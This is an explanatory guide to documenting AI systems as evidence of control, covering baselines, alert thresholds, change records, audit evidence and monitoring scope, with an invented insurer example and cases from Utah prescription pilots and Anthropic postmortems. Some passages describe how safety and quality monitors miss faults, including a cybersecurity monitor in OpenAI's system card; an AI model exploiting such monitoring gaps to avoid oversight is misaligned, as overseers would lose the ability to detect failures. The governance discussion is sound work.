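# Documentation practice for AI systems: recording baselines, thresholds, model changes and incidents as evidence of control

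## What makes a record evidence that an AI system is under control?

Documentation practice for AI systems means recording how a system should perform, how it performs in use, what people change in it and what they do when it fails. Organisations keep these records partly for their own staff, who forget things and change jobs, and partly for customers, auditors and regulators, who cannot watch the system at work. Outsiders need assurance, meaning evidence-backed statements that an organisation's governance, risk management and control processes are effective. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) take the term in this sense from the internal auditing profession in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*.

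A control is a measure meant to keep a system within approved limits, such as a test before release or a required approval. A record counts as evidence of control if someone who was not present can use it to check that the measure existed and worked. Its existence is usually easy to show, but showing that it worked takes other records, which somebody has to start keeping before anything goes wrong. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, list incomplete documentation and poor system logging among the organisational obstacles to auditing AI, and note that developers who work on several projects at once tend to see documentation as optional.

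### An insurer and a complaint

In this invented example, an insurer uses a model that sends each household claim either to fast payment, which takes two days, or to manual review by a claims handler. The insurer bought the model from a software company and chose the settings itself. On 9 September 2026, a customer claims for water damage from a burst pipe. The model sends the claim to manual review, where it waits seven weeks. In June, a neighbour with the same policy and much the same damage had received her money in two days. The customer complains in November, and the claims manager replies that the insurer tests and monitors its model.

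That reply may well be true, but the customer has no way to check it. To deal with the complaint properly, the insurer has to say what it expected of the model, what it observed, what had changed since June, and who decided.

NTIA's *AI System Documentation* (2024), from the US telecommunications agency's inquiry into AI accountability, quotes a similar list from a member of the public. Under that list, organisations that use AI should record what they deployed, what they changed between development and deployment, and what problems came up in use. As quoted, the list leaves out changes made after deployment and the people who approved them, both of which the insurer will need.

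The insurer should record what it expected as a baseline and a threshold. A baseline is the recorded performance, on stated data and by a stated method, with which staff compare later readings. The insurer's baseline is 20 per cent, the share of past claims that the model sent to manual review in a test before launch. A threshold is a value fixed in advance that requires a stated action when crossed. If more than 30 per cent of a week's claims go to manual review, an analyst must tell the claims manager. Fixing the threshold in advance matters because someone who has already seen the reading can choose a limit to fit it.

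The insurer's observations have to come from live use. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) give two reasons why tests before release are not enough in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Developers run these tests mostly in controlled settings that lack the variety of real use, and AI outputs often vary even when the input does not. The report is mainly about generative systems. A claims model may return the same score for the same claim every time, so the variety of real use matters more to the insurer, especially drift, which is a change over time in a system's inputs, in its outputs or in the relation between inputs and correct answers. After a storm, more water-damage claims arrive and the inputs drift. If fraudsters then start making false burst-pipe claims, a claim that looks like last year's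 honest ones may now need closer review, because the relation between inputs and correct answers has drifted too.

An AI system's behaviour can change even when its model does not. Suppose that on 17 August a member of staff, worried by a run of frauds, lowered the score at which a water-damage claim goes to manual review. The model's weights, the numbers that training produced, stayed the same, so anyone who checked only the model's version number would find no change. The cut-off score belongs to the configuration, which is everything besides the weights that shapes the system's behaviour, including prompts, retrieval data, tools, filters and sampling settings. A change record is an entry that lists what someone altered, why, the test results that supported the change, who approved it and how to reverse it.

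A signature alone is weak evidence of who decided. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), which proposes an architecture for running AI agents, treats a human decision as evidence in its own right and recommends recording the approver's identity and authority, the information that person saw, the decision, the time and any modifications. The information seen is probably the most useful item, and it is easy to leave out. A manager who saw only "anti-fraud adjustment, minor" did not knowingly approve a seven-week wait for people with wet kitchens. The same details matter in escalation, which means passing a problem to someone with more authority to act on it. An audit trail combines technical events and human decisions in time order, stored so that a reader can detect later alteration.

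An incident is an event in which an AI system contributed to harm, and a near miss is one in which it could have but did not. The customer's long wait was an incident if the model's routing helped to cause it and it left the customer living with the damage. If a handler had spotted the claim the next morning and paid it, the insurer would have had a near miss. OECD's *Name it to tame it* draws a similar line between an AI incident, which involves actual harm, and an AI hazard, which could plausibly lead to harm. Hazard is a broader category than near miss because it includes circumstances as well as events. The lowered cut-off was arguably a hazard from 17 August, before it was applied to any claim.

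The insurer is the operator, meaning the organisation that runs the system, whether or not it built it. The European Commission's *Article 3* text of the AI Act defines a provider as one that develops a system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority. The software company is therefore the provider and the insurer is the deployer. The Act uses "operator" more broadly, to include importers and distributors as well. Because the roles are split, the provider may hold test results and details of training data that the insurer needs for its answers.

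### A policy, a sound design and a working control

An insurer that says "We monitor the model" could mean that it has a policy requiring monitoring, that it has a check that can detect problems, or that its staff carried out that check every week, and each of these claims needs its own record.

| Claim | Record it needs | In the insurer's files | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| A policy exists | The approved text, with date and version | Monitoring policy, version 2 | Whether the check could catch the problem, and whether anyone runs it |
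| The control is well designed | The control's aim, the reasons for its limit and a trial on known cases | The 30 per cent rule, the analysis behind it and a test with deliberately misrouted claims | Whether staff follow it |
| The control operated throughout a period | An entry for every occasion on which it should have run | Thirteen weekly readings for the summer quarter, each with a name, a time and any action | Whether the design was any good |

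Financial auditors distinguish between a control's design and its operation. PCAOB's *AS 2201*, the US standard for audits of listed companies' controls over financial reporting, calls a control effective in design if it would meet its objective when people with the necessary authority and competence operate it as prescribed. It is effective in operation if it works as designed and the person performing it has that authority and competence. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) applies both tests to AI systems, and adds that an auditor should check a system's conduct records for integrity and completeness, since the organisation under audit produced them.

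The insurer's weekly check has a design flaw because it measures only the overall share of claims sent to manual review. Suppose 1,000 claims arrive in a week, 50 of them for water damage. At the baseline rate, 200 claims go to manual review, including 10 of the 50. After the August change, the model sends 40 of the 50, which raises the total to 230, or 23 per cent. Even if every water-damage claim went to review, the figure would reach only 24 per cent, well below the limit. An analyst could perform the check faultlessly for years and never see what had happened to this customer. The insurer needs to measure the review rate separately for each type of claim.

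A control can also fail in operation, for example when the analyst goes on holiday and nobody steps in, or when a reading crosses the limit and nobody reads the email about it. Several rules in the PCAOB standard apply well here. Tests over a longer period give more evidence than tests over a shorter one. A control need not run without any deviation to count as effective. An auditor needs less evidence to conclude that a control is not working than to conclude that it is. The auditor must also test a control directly rather than infer from the absence of errors that it works, so a quarter without complaints does not show that anybody at the insurer looked at the readings.

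In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao (2026) turns a loose statement into one that records can settle by requiring it to specify a policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the records required and who writes them, and a rule for reaching a verdict. The claims manager's sentence specifies none of these. A version that does might read: "In each week from 29 June to 27 September 2026, under version 2 of the monitoring policy, an analyst compared the share of claims sent to manual review with the 30 per cent limit and reported any breach to the claims manager." The records would be the platform's routing log, the analyst's sign-offs and the manager's inbox. One unreported breach would contradict the claim. If a week has no reading and there is no other way to find out what happened, the auditor cannot decide the claim and names the missing record.

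That last verdict keeps a gap in the evidence from being mistaken for good news. In an invented teaching example, Zhao describes a firm which states that a person approves every external email its AI agent sends. The agent's settings include an approval step, but settings show only what the agent could do, so a record of the run is needed to establish whether a person approved every email in a given month. Then one email turns up with a confirmation click in the chat window but no matching permission in the log of the server that issues permissions. If that log is complete, this email contradicts the firm's claim for that month.

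An auditor's access therefore limits which claims they can test. Gomez and colleagues sort what an internal auditor might see into structural information (policies, organisation charts), procedural information (system documentation, control designs), operational information (interviews, incident records) and technical information (logs, monitoring systems). With only structural and procedural information, an auditor can confirm that the insurer has a policy and judge the design of its check, but cannot tell whether anyone ran the check in September. ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI, makes similar distinctions. NIST's comparison of its own risk framework with the final draft of the standard lists the AI policy, the documentation of system design and the recording of event logs as separate items.

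### Why some evidence is stronger

The insurer might be asked what share of claims the model sent to manual review in the week of 7 September, and whether anyone looked at that figure. It could offer four kinds of evidence, from weakest to strongest.

An assertion made later is the least valuable evidence. In November the claims manager says that the analyst checked and the figure was normal. By then the manager knows about the complaint, has a department to defend, and may be confusing one week with another. Under the PCAOB's *AS 1105*, the companion standard on audit evidence, asking company staff is never enough by itself to support a conclusion about whether a control works.

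A note made at the time is better evidence than a later account. On 14 September the analyst wrote "23 per cent, under limit, no action". XRB's *International Standard on Auditing (New Zealand) 500, Audit Evidence* (2026) gives a very similar example, in which a written record made at the time of a meeting is more reliable than a later oral account of it. The analyst could not have shaped the note to fit a later complaint, but still chose what to write and may have copied the previous week's figure out of boredom.

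A machine-generated log, in which the claims platform records the time, score, route, model version and cut-off for every claim, is stronger evidence than the note. Neither the PCAOB nor the New Zealand list of what makes evidence reliable ranks logs above notes, but the program records each claim as it happens and by the same rule, whatever the result, while people write when they remember to and about what strikes them. This advantage lasts only if staff cannot edit the log or switch it off unnoticed, which is why tamper-evident storage matters. The PCAOB likewise treats information that a company produces as more reliable when the company's controls over it are effective. A log is not by itself an audit record, a term *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* reserves for records with rules on retention, access, integrity and accountability. A note is also better evidence of the reasons for a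 change. The log shows that the cut-off fell on 17 August, but only a note from the time is likely to show why.

The strongest evidence is a result that someone else has reproduced, because the reader doesn't have to take the first person's word for it. An internal auditor might redo the count from the week's 1,000 routing entries and also get 230. Or the auditor might run the customer's claim through the September version of the model, with the September cut-off, and find that it again goes to manual review. PCAOB ranks this kind of test, called re-performance, highest, above inspecting documents, observing staff and asking questions. But recounting a doctored log reproduces the doctored figure, and a matching rerun confirms what the model did with the claim without showing whether that was the right decision.

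Under the PCAOB standard, more evidence of the same type cannot make up for poor quality. XRB notes that consistent evidence from different sources ordinarily gives more assurance than the same items considered individually. One routing log that agrees with the bank's payment dates is better evidence than five managers' recollections of a normal September. The wording of these rules may change soon. The IAASB, which sets international auditing standards, is taking comments until 15 December 2026 on its *Proposed Revisions for Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026), which include a new definition of audit evidence for a digital environment.

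A comparable scale already exists for AI. *Local Is Not a Sufficient Privacy Boundary* (2026), on AI features built into operating systems, grades evidence from weakest to strongest: a policy assertion, an inspectable design or configuration, a record of actual execution, and a validation package that includes failed cases and tests repeated after changes. It grades the evidence separately from the test's outcome, which seems right because an excellent log may show that a control failed.

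### Snapshots and running records

Much of the best-known work on AI documentation describes a system at one moment. In 2018 Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets for datasets, based on the sheets that accompany electronic components, to explain why and how people collected a dataset and what its limits are. The same year IBM researchers proposed FactSheets for AI services, based on suppliers' declarations that a product conforms to a standard. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues followed in 2019 with model cards, short reports on a trained model's intended uses and test results. System cards, which Meta and OpenAI began to publish in 2022, cover a whole product, including the parts around the model.

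These documents help people decide whether and how to use a dataset or a system, so a snapshot suits them. *AI Governance Control Stack for Operational Stability* (2026) counts model cards among the artefacts that can demonstrate a control, but it also says that controls must produce verifiable artefacts and not just declarations. A model card can meet that requirement only as evidence of what the provider stated about a given version on a given date. The software company's model card belongs in the insurer's file as part of what the insurer expected, but it cannot contain the cut-off that the insurer chose in August or the routing figures for September.

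Those facts can come only from records that keep old entries when new ones are added, such as the routing log, the weekly readings, the change records and the incident file. Providers often update a model card on a web page in place, so the earlier expectation is lost unless the insurer kept a dated copy. The insurer also has to link the card to the log. To support the claim that a deployed agent is the one its operator documented, Zhao requires identifiers in the run records that match the documented version, so each routing entry should include the model version and the cut-off in force.

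*The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* (2026) advises anyone buying an AI system to "ask for records, not descriptions". A buyer can request a sample of real output records, have an independent party check them, and then ask the vendor to restore the evidence for an output from before the latest update. The restoration test is the hardest, and it matters because most audits happen after a system has changed. If the software company replaced the claims model in October and kept no copy of the old one, the insurer can still count how many claims went to manual review in September, but nobody can rerun the customer's claim.

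## What should be recorded about the scope of monitoring and the performance baseline?

Nobody at the insurer had recorded the decision to count all claims together in the weekly check, so nothing prompted anyone to question it. A scope record states what an organisation monitors in its AI system, how closely, and what it does not monitor. A baseline record gives the baseline figure with enough detail for a reader to judge whether a later comparison with it is fair.

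### The fields of a scope record

Government lawyers may end up with something similar. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, proposes that US agencies keep a "Model and System Dossier" on the purpose, evaluation, monitoring and versions of each AI system they use in administrative action. An insurer can manage with a page. In December 2026, having dealt with the complaint, it might write this:

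| Field | The insurer's entry | Why it is there |
|---|---|---|
| System and version | Claims model 4.2 with cut-off table 17 | Staff can't compare readings if they don't know which settings produced them |
| Intended use | Sends household claims to fast payment or manual review; never refuses a claim | Nobody has tested the model for any other use |
| Vendor components | Model and fraud score, both from the software company | The supplier can change them without the insurer noticing |
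| Signals collected | Score, route and time of each claim; handlers' verdicts; complaints | A fault that affects none of these stays invisible |
| Share of cases sampled | Routes: every claim. Verdicts: 50 random claims a week, about 5 per cent | Rare faults can slip through a small sample |
| Frequency | Routes weekly, verdicts monthly | Limits how long a fault can run unseen |
| Subgroups | Type of claim, region, online or telephone | An average can hide a large change in a small group |
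| Known blind spots | Fraud among fast-paid claims outside the sample; customers who wait and never complain | Tells staff where they need another source of information |
| Owner and review date | Head of claims analysis; 1 March 2027, or earlier if the model, settings or use change | Someone has to notice when the page is out of date |

The sample of 50 has to be random. In ordinary work, handlers see only the claims that the model sends them, so they learn a lot about claims that didn't need a review but almost nothing about claims that needed one and were paid in two days. If handlers chose which fast payments to check, they would pick the suspicious ones, and the insurer would learn little about the rest.

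After the August change, the model sent about 30 extra water-damage claims to review each week. A weekly check by type of claim would have caught the problem after about 30 extra claims, and a quarterly check after nearly 400. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) recommends setting a target for the average time between the start of an incident and its detection. An organisation can use that target to work out how often to check. The paper also recommends writing down how much monitoring each level of risk requires, and revising that document after a model update, a change in where people use the system or a new sign of risk. The insurer's last entry names such events as well as a calendar date, because a date alone would miss them.

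The owner needs the authority to add a signal or pay for more sampling, because an analyst who can only run the report cannot expand the monitoring when it falls short.

### Utah's acne pilot

Human review of an AI system often starts out complete and is later reduced, so the scope record has to show how much review applied and when. On 5 October 2026 Nolla Health, a digital health company, began a one-year pilot in Utah in which an AI system prescribes acne treatments without a doctor's visit. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) reports that the company announced in advance how human review would decrease.

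In the first stage, which covers the first 100 patients and lasts at least four weeks, two physicians independently approve every prescription before it reaches the patient. In the second, which covers up to 500 patients and lasts at least eight weeks, the system issues prescriptions directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly. After that, a physician reviews a 10 per cent sample each month, plus every case with an escalation or a side effect. The company may move to a looser stage only if it meets safety targets, including 95 per cent agreement with physicians and no serious adverse events, and has written approval from the state.

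KSL's news report *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* describes the middle stage slightly differently, as the next 500 or so patients, which would mean full review ends at around patient 600 instead of patient 500. The scope record should state the exact cutoff so that an auditor can tell whether a physician should have reviewed patient 550.

The company can't reduce the review on its own. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) requires it to follow the safety protocol in its proposal, which forms part of the contract, and any amendment must be in writing and signed by every party. Cutting the final sample from 10 to 5 per cent without such an amendment would therefore be a breach. The agreement also requires an effective plan to monitor risks, and states that it does not endorse the technology.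 According to KSL, the company reports monthly to the state on matters such as patient numbers and observed outcomes.

Readers of those reports need to know which stage they come from. If none of the first 100 patients has a serious adverse event, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 100 at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. If there are none in 500 patients, that limit falls to about 0.6 in 100. Similarly, an agreement rate of 95 out of 100 is consistent with a true rate from roughly 89 to 98 per cent.

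The final stage has a different weakness, which is that a random sample can miss rare errors. Suppose the system issues 1,000 prescriptions in a month and ten of them have errors that no patient reports. A random sample of 100 has about a one-in-three chance of containing none of the ten. According to KSL, patients also answer weekly check-ins, which should catch some of these errors, but only if the patient notices something wrong.

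Utah has set stricter requirements for Legion, a company whose AI renews psychiatric prescriptions. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, physicians review the first 250 requests before the prescription goes out and must agree with more than 98 per cent of them. They review the next 1,000 afterwards and must agree with more than 99 per cent, before monthly random sampling begins. The threshold thus rises when patients lose the protection of prior review. The larger number of cases makes the higher threshold meaningful, because in 100 cases the difference between 98 and 99 per cent is a single disagreement.

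### Writing down what nobody watches

If the insurer's file doesn't mention fraud among fast-paid claims, the insurer may have looked and found none, or it may never have looked. Zhao's rule that a missing record leaves an assertion undecided helps an auditor later. A list of blind spots helps earlier, because staff can arrange another way to learn of problems there. It also shows afterwards which gaps the organisation knew of and accepted. Some organisations therefore have a reason not to make a list, since an admitted gap looks bad in court, but leaving a gap unrecorded doesn't remove it.

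The best figures on how much automated monitors miss come from Microsoft's incident database. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) covers incidents from June 2020 to February 2024 that engineers had mitigated or resolved. Hundreds of thousands of them concerned generative AI services such as Azure OpenAI, through which customers use OpenAI's models. For comparison, the study includes an equal number from other cloud services over the same period.

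Engineers and customers reported 38.3 per cent of the generative AI incidents, and automated monitors detected the rest. For other services, they reported only 13.7 per cent. False alarms made up 11.0 per cent of the incidents that monitors reported for generative AI, against 3.8 per cent for other services. Engineers therefore hadn't simply set the monitors to alert too rarely, since one would expect that to produce fewer false alarms.

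Chen and colleagues attribute the gap partly to immaturity, as 45.9 per cent of the generative AI services were still in development or preview and teams had adapted many of the monitors from frameworks for other kinds of service. The monitors were also less varied, with about 26 distinct monitors for every 100 incidents they reported, compared with 74 for other services. One monitor in the study raises an incident when more than 4 per cent of calls fail within an hour, so it can't detect a call that succeeds but returns nonsense. In a closer study of severe incidents, 14.5 per cent involved invalid output or a faulty content filter while the service itself appeared to work, and users often spotted these.

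These data come from one company and end in early 2024. Most of the severe incidents were slowdowns, outages and failed deployments, so the 38.3 per cent caught by people is not a reliable estimate for a claims model. The database also contains only incidents that a person or a monitor caught. Nobody knows how many incidents both missed, and monitors probably caught less than 61.7 per cent of all incidents, which was their share of the recorded ones.

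Still, the study makes a good case for counting complaints as a monitoring signal, with a named person who reads them. Sidhu and colleagues go further, arguing that for some incidents, especially those that affect many people slightly, providers and deployers depend entirely on reports from the people affected. The insurer's customer might never have complained if she hadn't known that her neighbour had been paid in two days.

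Developers' published policies give outsiders limited help in finding the blind spots. Sidhu and colleagues compared the safety and security frameworks of 11 AI developers, marking each practice as explicit, vague or absent. No practice was explicit in all 11. Eight developers explicitly offered bug bounties (payments to outsiders who find flaws), and six had channels for reporting problems. Seven described monitoring users. Six described monitoring outputs, and the other five mentioned it only vaguely. Only Microsoft and Nvidia described ways to trace what happens to their systems or outputs downstream.

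The comparison covers only what companies publish, and they may well do more in private. It also rests on judgement calls. For example, Sidhu and colleagues describe xAI's disclosure programme as including bug bounties, yet mark the company as ambiguous on that point. Still, it is significant that the most common explicit practice relies on outsiders to find faults, although these bounties mostly concern security. The insurer should ask its supplier what it monitors in the claims model and record the answer under vendor components. If the supplier won't answer, the insurer should record that under blind spots.

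### The baseline record

The insurer's existing baseline is the share of claims the model sends to review, 20 per cent, which does not show whether the model routes claims correctly. To measure that, the insurer needs claims with known answers. Suppose experienced handlers labelled 2,000 randomly chosen past claims "fast" or "review", and the model's route matched the label for 1,840 of them, or 92 per cent.

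| Field | The insurer's entry |
|---|---|
| Dataset version | Labelled household claims, version 3, stored as a read-only copy |
| Time window | Claims received from 1 January to 31 December 2025 |
| Metric definition | Share of claims for which the model's route matches the handlers' label; two handlers label each claim and a third settles disagreements |
| Sample size | 2,000, including 100 for water damage |
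| Uncertainty | 92 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of 90.8 to 93.2 |
| Subgroup results | Water damage: 92 of 100 correct, give or take about 5 points; other types listed separately |
| Delay before true outcomes are known | 90 days |

A different sample of 2,000 claims would have given a slightly different figure, and the interval shows by how much. The usual formula for its half-width is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the observed share and n is the number of claims. Here that is 1.96 × √(0.92 × 0.08/2,000) = 0.012, or about 1.2 percentage points either side. If the insurer drew many such samples and calculated an interval from each, about 95 per cent of the intervals would contain the model's true accuracy on claims of this kind.

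A later reading also has sampling error. Two samples of 2,000 claims can differ by 1.7 percentage points even when performance has not changed. A fall from 92 to 91 per cent is therefore weak evidence of decline, and a reader can see this only if the record gives the sample size.

The interval covers only random sampling variation. It does not account for labelling errors or for a sample that doesn't represent the claims the model will process. A sample of 2,000 claims from the week of one storm would produce an interval just as narrow but much less useful. A twelve-month window at least includes every season.

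The metric needs a full definition because "92 per cent accurate" doesn't show how often claims need review or which kinds of error the model made. In the test the model sent 400 claims to review. Suppose 100 of those didn't need it, and the model also paid 60 claims fast that handlers would have reviewed, which together make up the 160 errors. Only 360 claims then needed review, so paying every claim fast without a model would have scored 82 per cent. Accuracy also counts a customer's seven-week wait the same as a payment to a fraudster, so the insurer should record the two kinds of error separately.

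Handlers also disagree with one another. The State of Utah reported that, in an earlier pilot of Doctronic's AI for renewing prescriptions, clinicians agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. This is more informative than an agreement rate alone. If two of the insurer's handlers agree on only 93 per cent of claims, a model that agrees with them on 92 per cent is close to the best this test can measure.

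The margin of error is wider for small groups. With 100 water-damage claims, it is 5.3 points. To reduce it to 1.2 points, the insurer would have to label 2,000 water-damage claims, which is every one it receives in 40 weeks. A compromise is to label extra claims from the groups it worries about. Labelling 400 water-damage claims reduces the margin to 2.7 points, but the insurer then has to weight the results when it calculates the overall figure, or water damage will count for too much.

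The delay is the field people most easily forget. Handlers label each claim 90 days after it arrives, when most reviews have finished and most frauds have come to light. If they labelled each claim as soon as it closed, quick and simple claims would dominate every early reading. But the wait means that accuracy for the week of 17 August isn't available until mid-November, about when the customer complained. Routes are available the same day. There are usually 10 water-damage reviews a week, and chance alone would rarely take that above 16, but after the change there were 40. That increase would have given the insurer a reason to look in August, though routes alone can't establish that the model was wrong.

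### What language models add

Unlike the claims model, a language model usually picks each word at random from a list of likely ones, so the same request can produce a good answer on one run and a bad one on the next. The baseline record therefore has to include how many times the testers ran each case.

Suppose the insurer starts using a language model to summarise customers' letters for its handlers. It tests 200 letters, runs each one ten times, and finds that 92 per cent of the 2,000 summaries are accurate. The earlier margin of 1.2 points would be too narrow here, because there are only 200 different letters and the model may get a confusing letter wrong every time. The variance of the average is (B + W/k)/n, where B is the variation between letters, W the variation between runs of the same letter, k the number of runs and n the number of letters. More runs shrink only the W part. If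 three-quarters of the variation lies between letters, the margin is 3.3 points, compared with 3.8 for a single run of each letter. The extra runs also show whether the model fails on the same letters each time or on different ones, which is worth recording.

The record also needs the exact prompt and settings. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, learned this in the spring of 2026 with Claude Code, its programming tool. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes how engineers added a line to the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with each user request. The line asked for at most 25 words between uses of a tool and, for most tasks, at most 100 in a final response. Anthropic released the change on 16 April, after several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. Engineers then tested the prompt with lines removed, on a broader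 set of evaluations, and one evaluation showed a 3 per cent drop. Anthropic withdrew the line on 20 April.

In March, Anthropic had also lowered the tool's default reasoning effort, which sets how long the model works on a problem, and it reversed that change after complaints. A baseline identified only by the model's name would have missed both changes. The entry should contain the full text of the prompt, the effort level, the length limit and the sampling settings, such as temperature, which controls how random the word choice is.

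The record should also describe the test conditions. One of the Claude Code bugs made the model keep losing its earlier reasoning, but only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. A test that opens a fresh session for every task can't trigger it. Anthropic has also said that more of its staff will use the exact public version of the tool, rather than the version it uses to try out new features. The insurer should note whether it tested the version that its handlers use.

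Many organisations have a second language model grade the answers, because human graders are slow and expensive. The score then depends partly on the grader, so the record should include the grader's version and instructions. If the supplier updates the grader and the new version is stricter, the score may fall from 92 to 89 per cent even if the summaries haven't changed. The insurer can check for this by keeping the old summaries and having both versions grade them. Because a grader can be consistent and still be wrong, the insurer should also have handlers grade some of the summaries.

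### A real fault that the evaluations missed

Even a careful baseline can miss a fault that affects few cases. In early August 2025 some users began to complain that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces the complaints to three bugs in the infrastructure that runs the models. From 5 August, the system sent about 0.8 per cent of requests for one model, Sonnet 4, to servers configured for much longer inputs. A routine load-balancing change on 29 August greatly increased that share, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, 16 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers. Software releases in late August introduced the other two bugs, one of which occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions.

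Anthropic checked quality with benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance metrics. Its engineers also made spot checks and released changes to small groups first. The evaluations didn't detect the problems users were describing, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Anthropic also admits it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. Staff knew complaints were increasing online but had no clear way to connect them to particular changes. Privacy controls limited when engineers could read users' conversations, which protected users but slowed the investigation.

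A fault like this may not show up in the overall success rate. If 0.8 per cent of requests go wrong, that rate can fall by at most 0.8 points, even if every one of those answers is useless. That is less than the 1.2-point margin on the insurer's 2,000 claims. Yet about 30 per cent of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. Some were affected much more than others, because the system tended to send a user's later messages to the same wrong server. The fault would therefore have looked much smaller if performance was measured per request than if it was measured per user.

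Subgroups can be technical categories as well as groups of people. The misrouting peaked at 0.18 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's cloud platform and stayed below 0.0004 per cent on Google's. Results broken down by platform and server type would have been more likely to expose the fault than a single average, provided someone had listed those categories beforehand.

Anthropic responded with evaluations that distinguish more reliably between working and broken versions, and promised to run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve real users. It also asked users to keep sending reports. Outsiders can't check the percentages in the company's account, though the account is unflattering to the company.

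The insurer can copy the idea of testing the live system cheaply by running its 2,000 labelled claims through it every week. If nothing has changed, the model will get exactly 1,840 right. With the August cut-off in place, it would have sent 80 of the 100 water-damage claims to review instead of 20, which could have added as many as 60 errors and lowered accuracy by as much as 3 points. The claims are the same each time, so the sampling margin doesn't affect the comparison. But the insurer needs freshly labelled claims to detect accuracy lost to drift, because last year's claims contain none of this year's frauds.

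### When a baseline may be replaced

A baseline can go out of date, for example when the insurer adopts a new model, extends the old one to rented flats, or discovers that handlers mislabelled part of the test set. A new metric or grader also calls for a new baseline. The passage of time is a weaker reason to replace a baseline, and a fall in performance does not justify replacing it.

Suppose a model's accuracy slips by 0.3 points a month, and an alert goes off when a reading is at least one point below the baseline. Each month an analyst resets the baseline to the latest reading. The alert never goes off, because every comparison shows a loss of only 0.3 points. After a year accuracy has dropped 3.6 points, from 92 to 88.4 per cent. If the analyst had kept the original baseline, the alert would have gone off in the fourth month, when the loss reached 1.2 points.

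That calculation assumes exact readings, but the insurer's are far from exact. With 50 labelled claims a week, it has about 200 a month, which gives a margin of 3.8 points, so the analyst cannot detect a monthly decline of 0.3 points. The insurer can instead pool several months of readings and compare them with the original baseline. In the last quarter of the year it labels about 650 claims, and their accuracy averages 3.3 points below that baseline. The margin on that difference is about 2.7 points, so the insurer can detect the decline, but only if it kept the original figure.

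Sidhu and colleagues recommend recalibrating statistical baselines at set intervals, such as monthly or quarterly, and after model updates or large shifts in the data. They also recommend that organisations log and validate each recalibration. The logging is essential because an analyst who recalibrates every month without looking back at the older figures is following the same routine that hid the 3.6 points. A rolling baseline is still useful, since claims in January differ from claims in July and comparing this month with last month is a good way to catch a sudden break. It is sensible to keep a rolling baseline for sudden changes and a fixed one for slow losses, and to report both.

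When the insurer replaces the fixed baseline, it should run the old and new versions on the same claims so that a reader can separate a change in the model from a change in the baseline. The entry should contain both results, the reason, the approver's name and the total change since launch. Managers are entitled to accept 88.4 per cent, but they should sign this as a decision to accept lower accuracy rather than as a "baseline update".

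## How are alert thresholds set, and what should be recorded when one is crossed?

The insurer can compare readings with a baseline, but it also needs a threshold to decide when to act. Setting that threshold involves a trade-off between false alarms and late detection. If the threshold is close to the baseline, staff spend time investigating random variation, but if it is far below, a real failure can continue for weeks before anyone looks.

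### False alarms and missed failures

The insurer labels 50 randomly chosen claims a week, which is too few for a weekly accuracy alert. Suppose the alert goes off whenever the model routes fewer than 90 per cent of them correctly. If the model's accuracy were still at its baseline of 92 per cent, the alert would go off by chance in about 21 per cent of weeks. If accuracy fell to 88 per cent, it would go off in only 56 per cent of weeks. So suppose the insurer pays for 400 labels a week instead.

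For a baseline of 92 per cent and a sample of 400, the standard error, the typical distance between a sample's figure and the true one, is √(0.92 × 0.08/400), or about 1.36 percentage points. An alert at 90 per cent is about one and a half standard errors below the baseline. A common alternative is to set the alert three standard errors below, at 87.9 per cent.

| Alert when the week's figure is below | False alarms, true accuracy 92% | Chance per week of catching a fall to 88% | Chance per week of catching a fall to 90% |
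|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7% of weeks | 89% | 50% |
| 87.9% | 0.1% of weeks | 48% | 8% |

These are normal approximations, and exact counts differ from them by up to four points. They also treat the baseline as exact, although it has its own margin of 1.2 points.

The manager can make a rough estimate of the consequences of each choice. The insurer receives about 1,000 claims a week, so a fall to 88 per cent means 40 more claims on the wrong route every week. The higher alert catches that fall after 1.1 weeks of readings on average and the lower one after 2.1, so with the lower alert about 40 more customers get a bad decision each time. The lower alert also gives the analyst three or four fewer false alarms a year. If a false alarm takes a day to clear up, the higher alert, at 90 per cent, looks like the better choice. It also catches a fall to 90 per cent after two weeks on average, compared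 with twelve for the lower alert.

False alarms also lead people to stop believing the alert. If accuracy really falls about once a year, nearly four in five of the alarms at 90 per cent will be false. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report on a programming model, describes an automated monitor that looks for dangerous cybersecurity content in users' conversations. On a set of deliberately difficult examples, the monitor caught 88.8 per cent of the risky model responses, but only 24.1 per cent of the responses it flagged were in fact risky. OpenAI explains that it would rather block some harmless use than let dangerous use through. It also lists false positives among the remaining risks, because a flood of them can delay the discovery of a real attacker. The insurer's file should likewise record the reason for its choice and the known drawback.

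### The population stability index

Accuracy readings arrive 90 days late because the handlers wait that long to label claims. Many organisations therefore also watch for shifts in a model's inputs or scores, which they can measure the same day. The usual measure in lending is the population stability index (PSI). An analyst sorts scores into bands, compares each band's current share with its baseline share, and adds up

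(current share − baseline share) × ln(current share / baseline share)

over all the bands. Each term is zero or positive, so a rise in one band can't cancel a fall in another.

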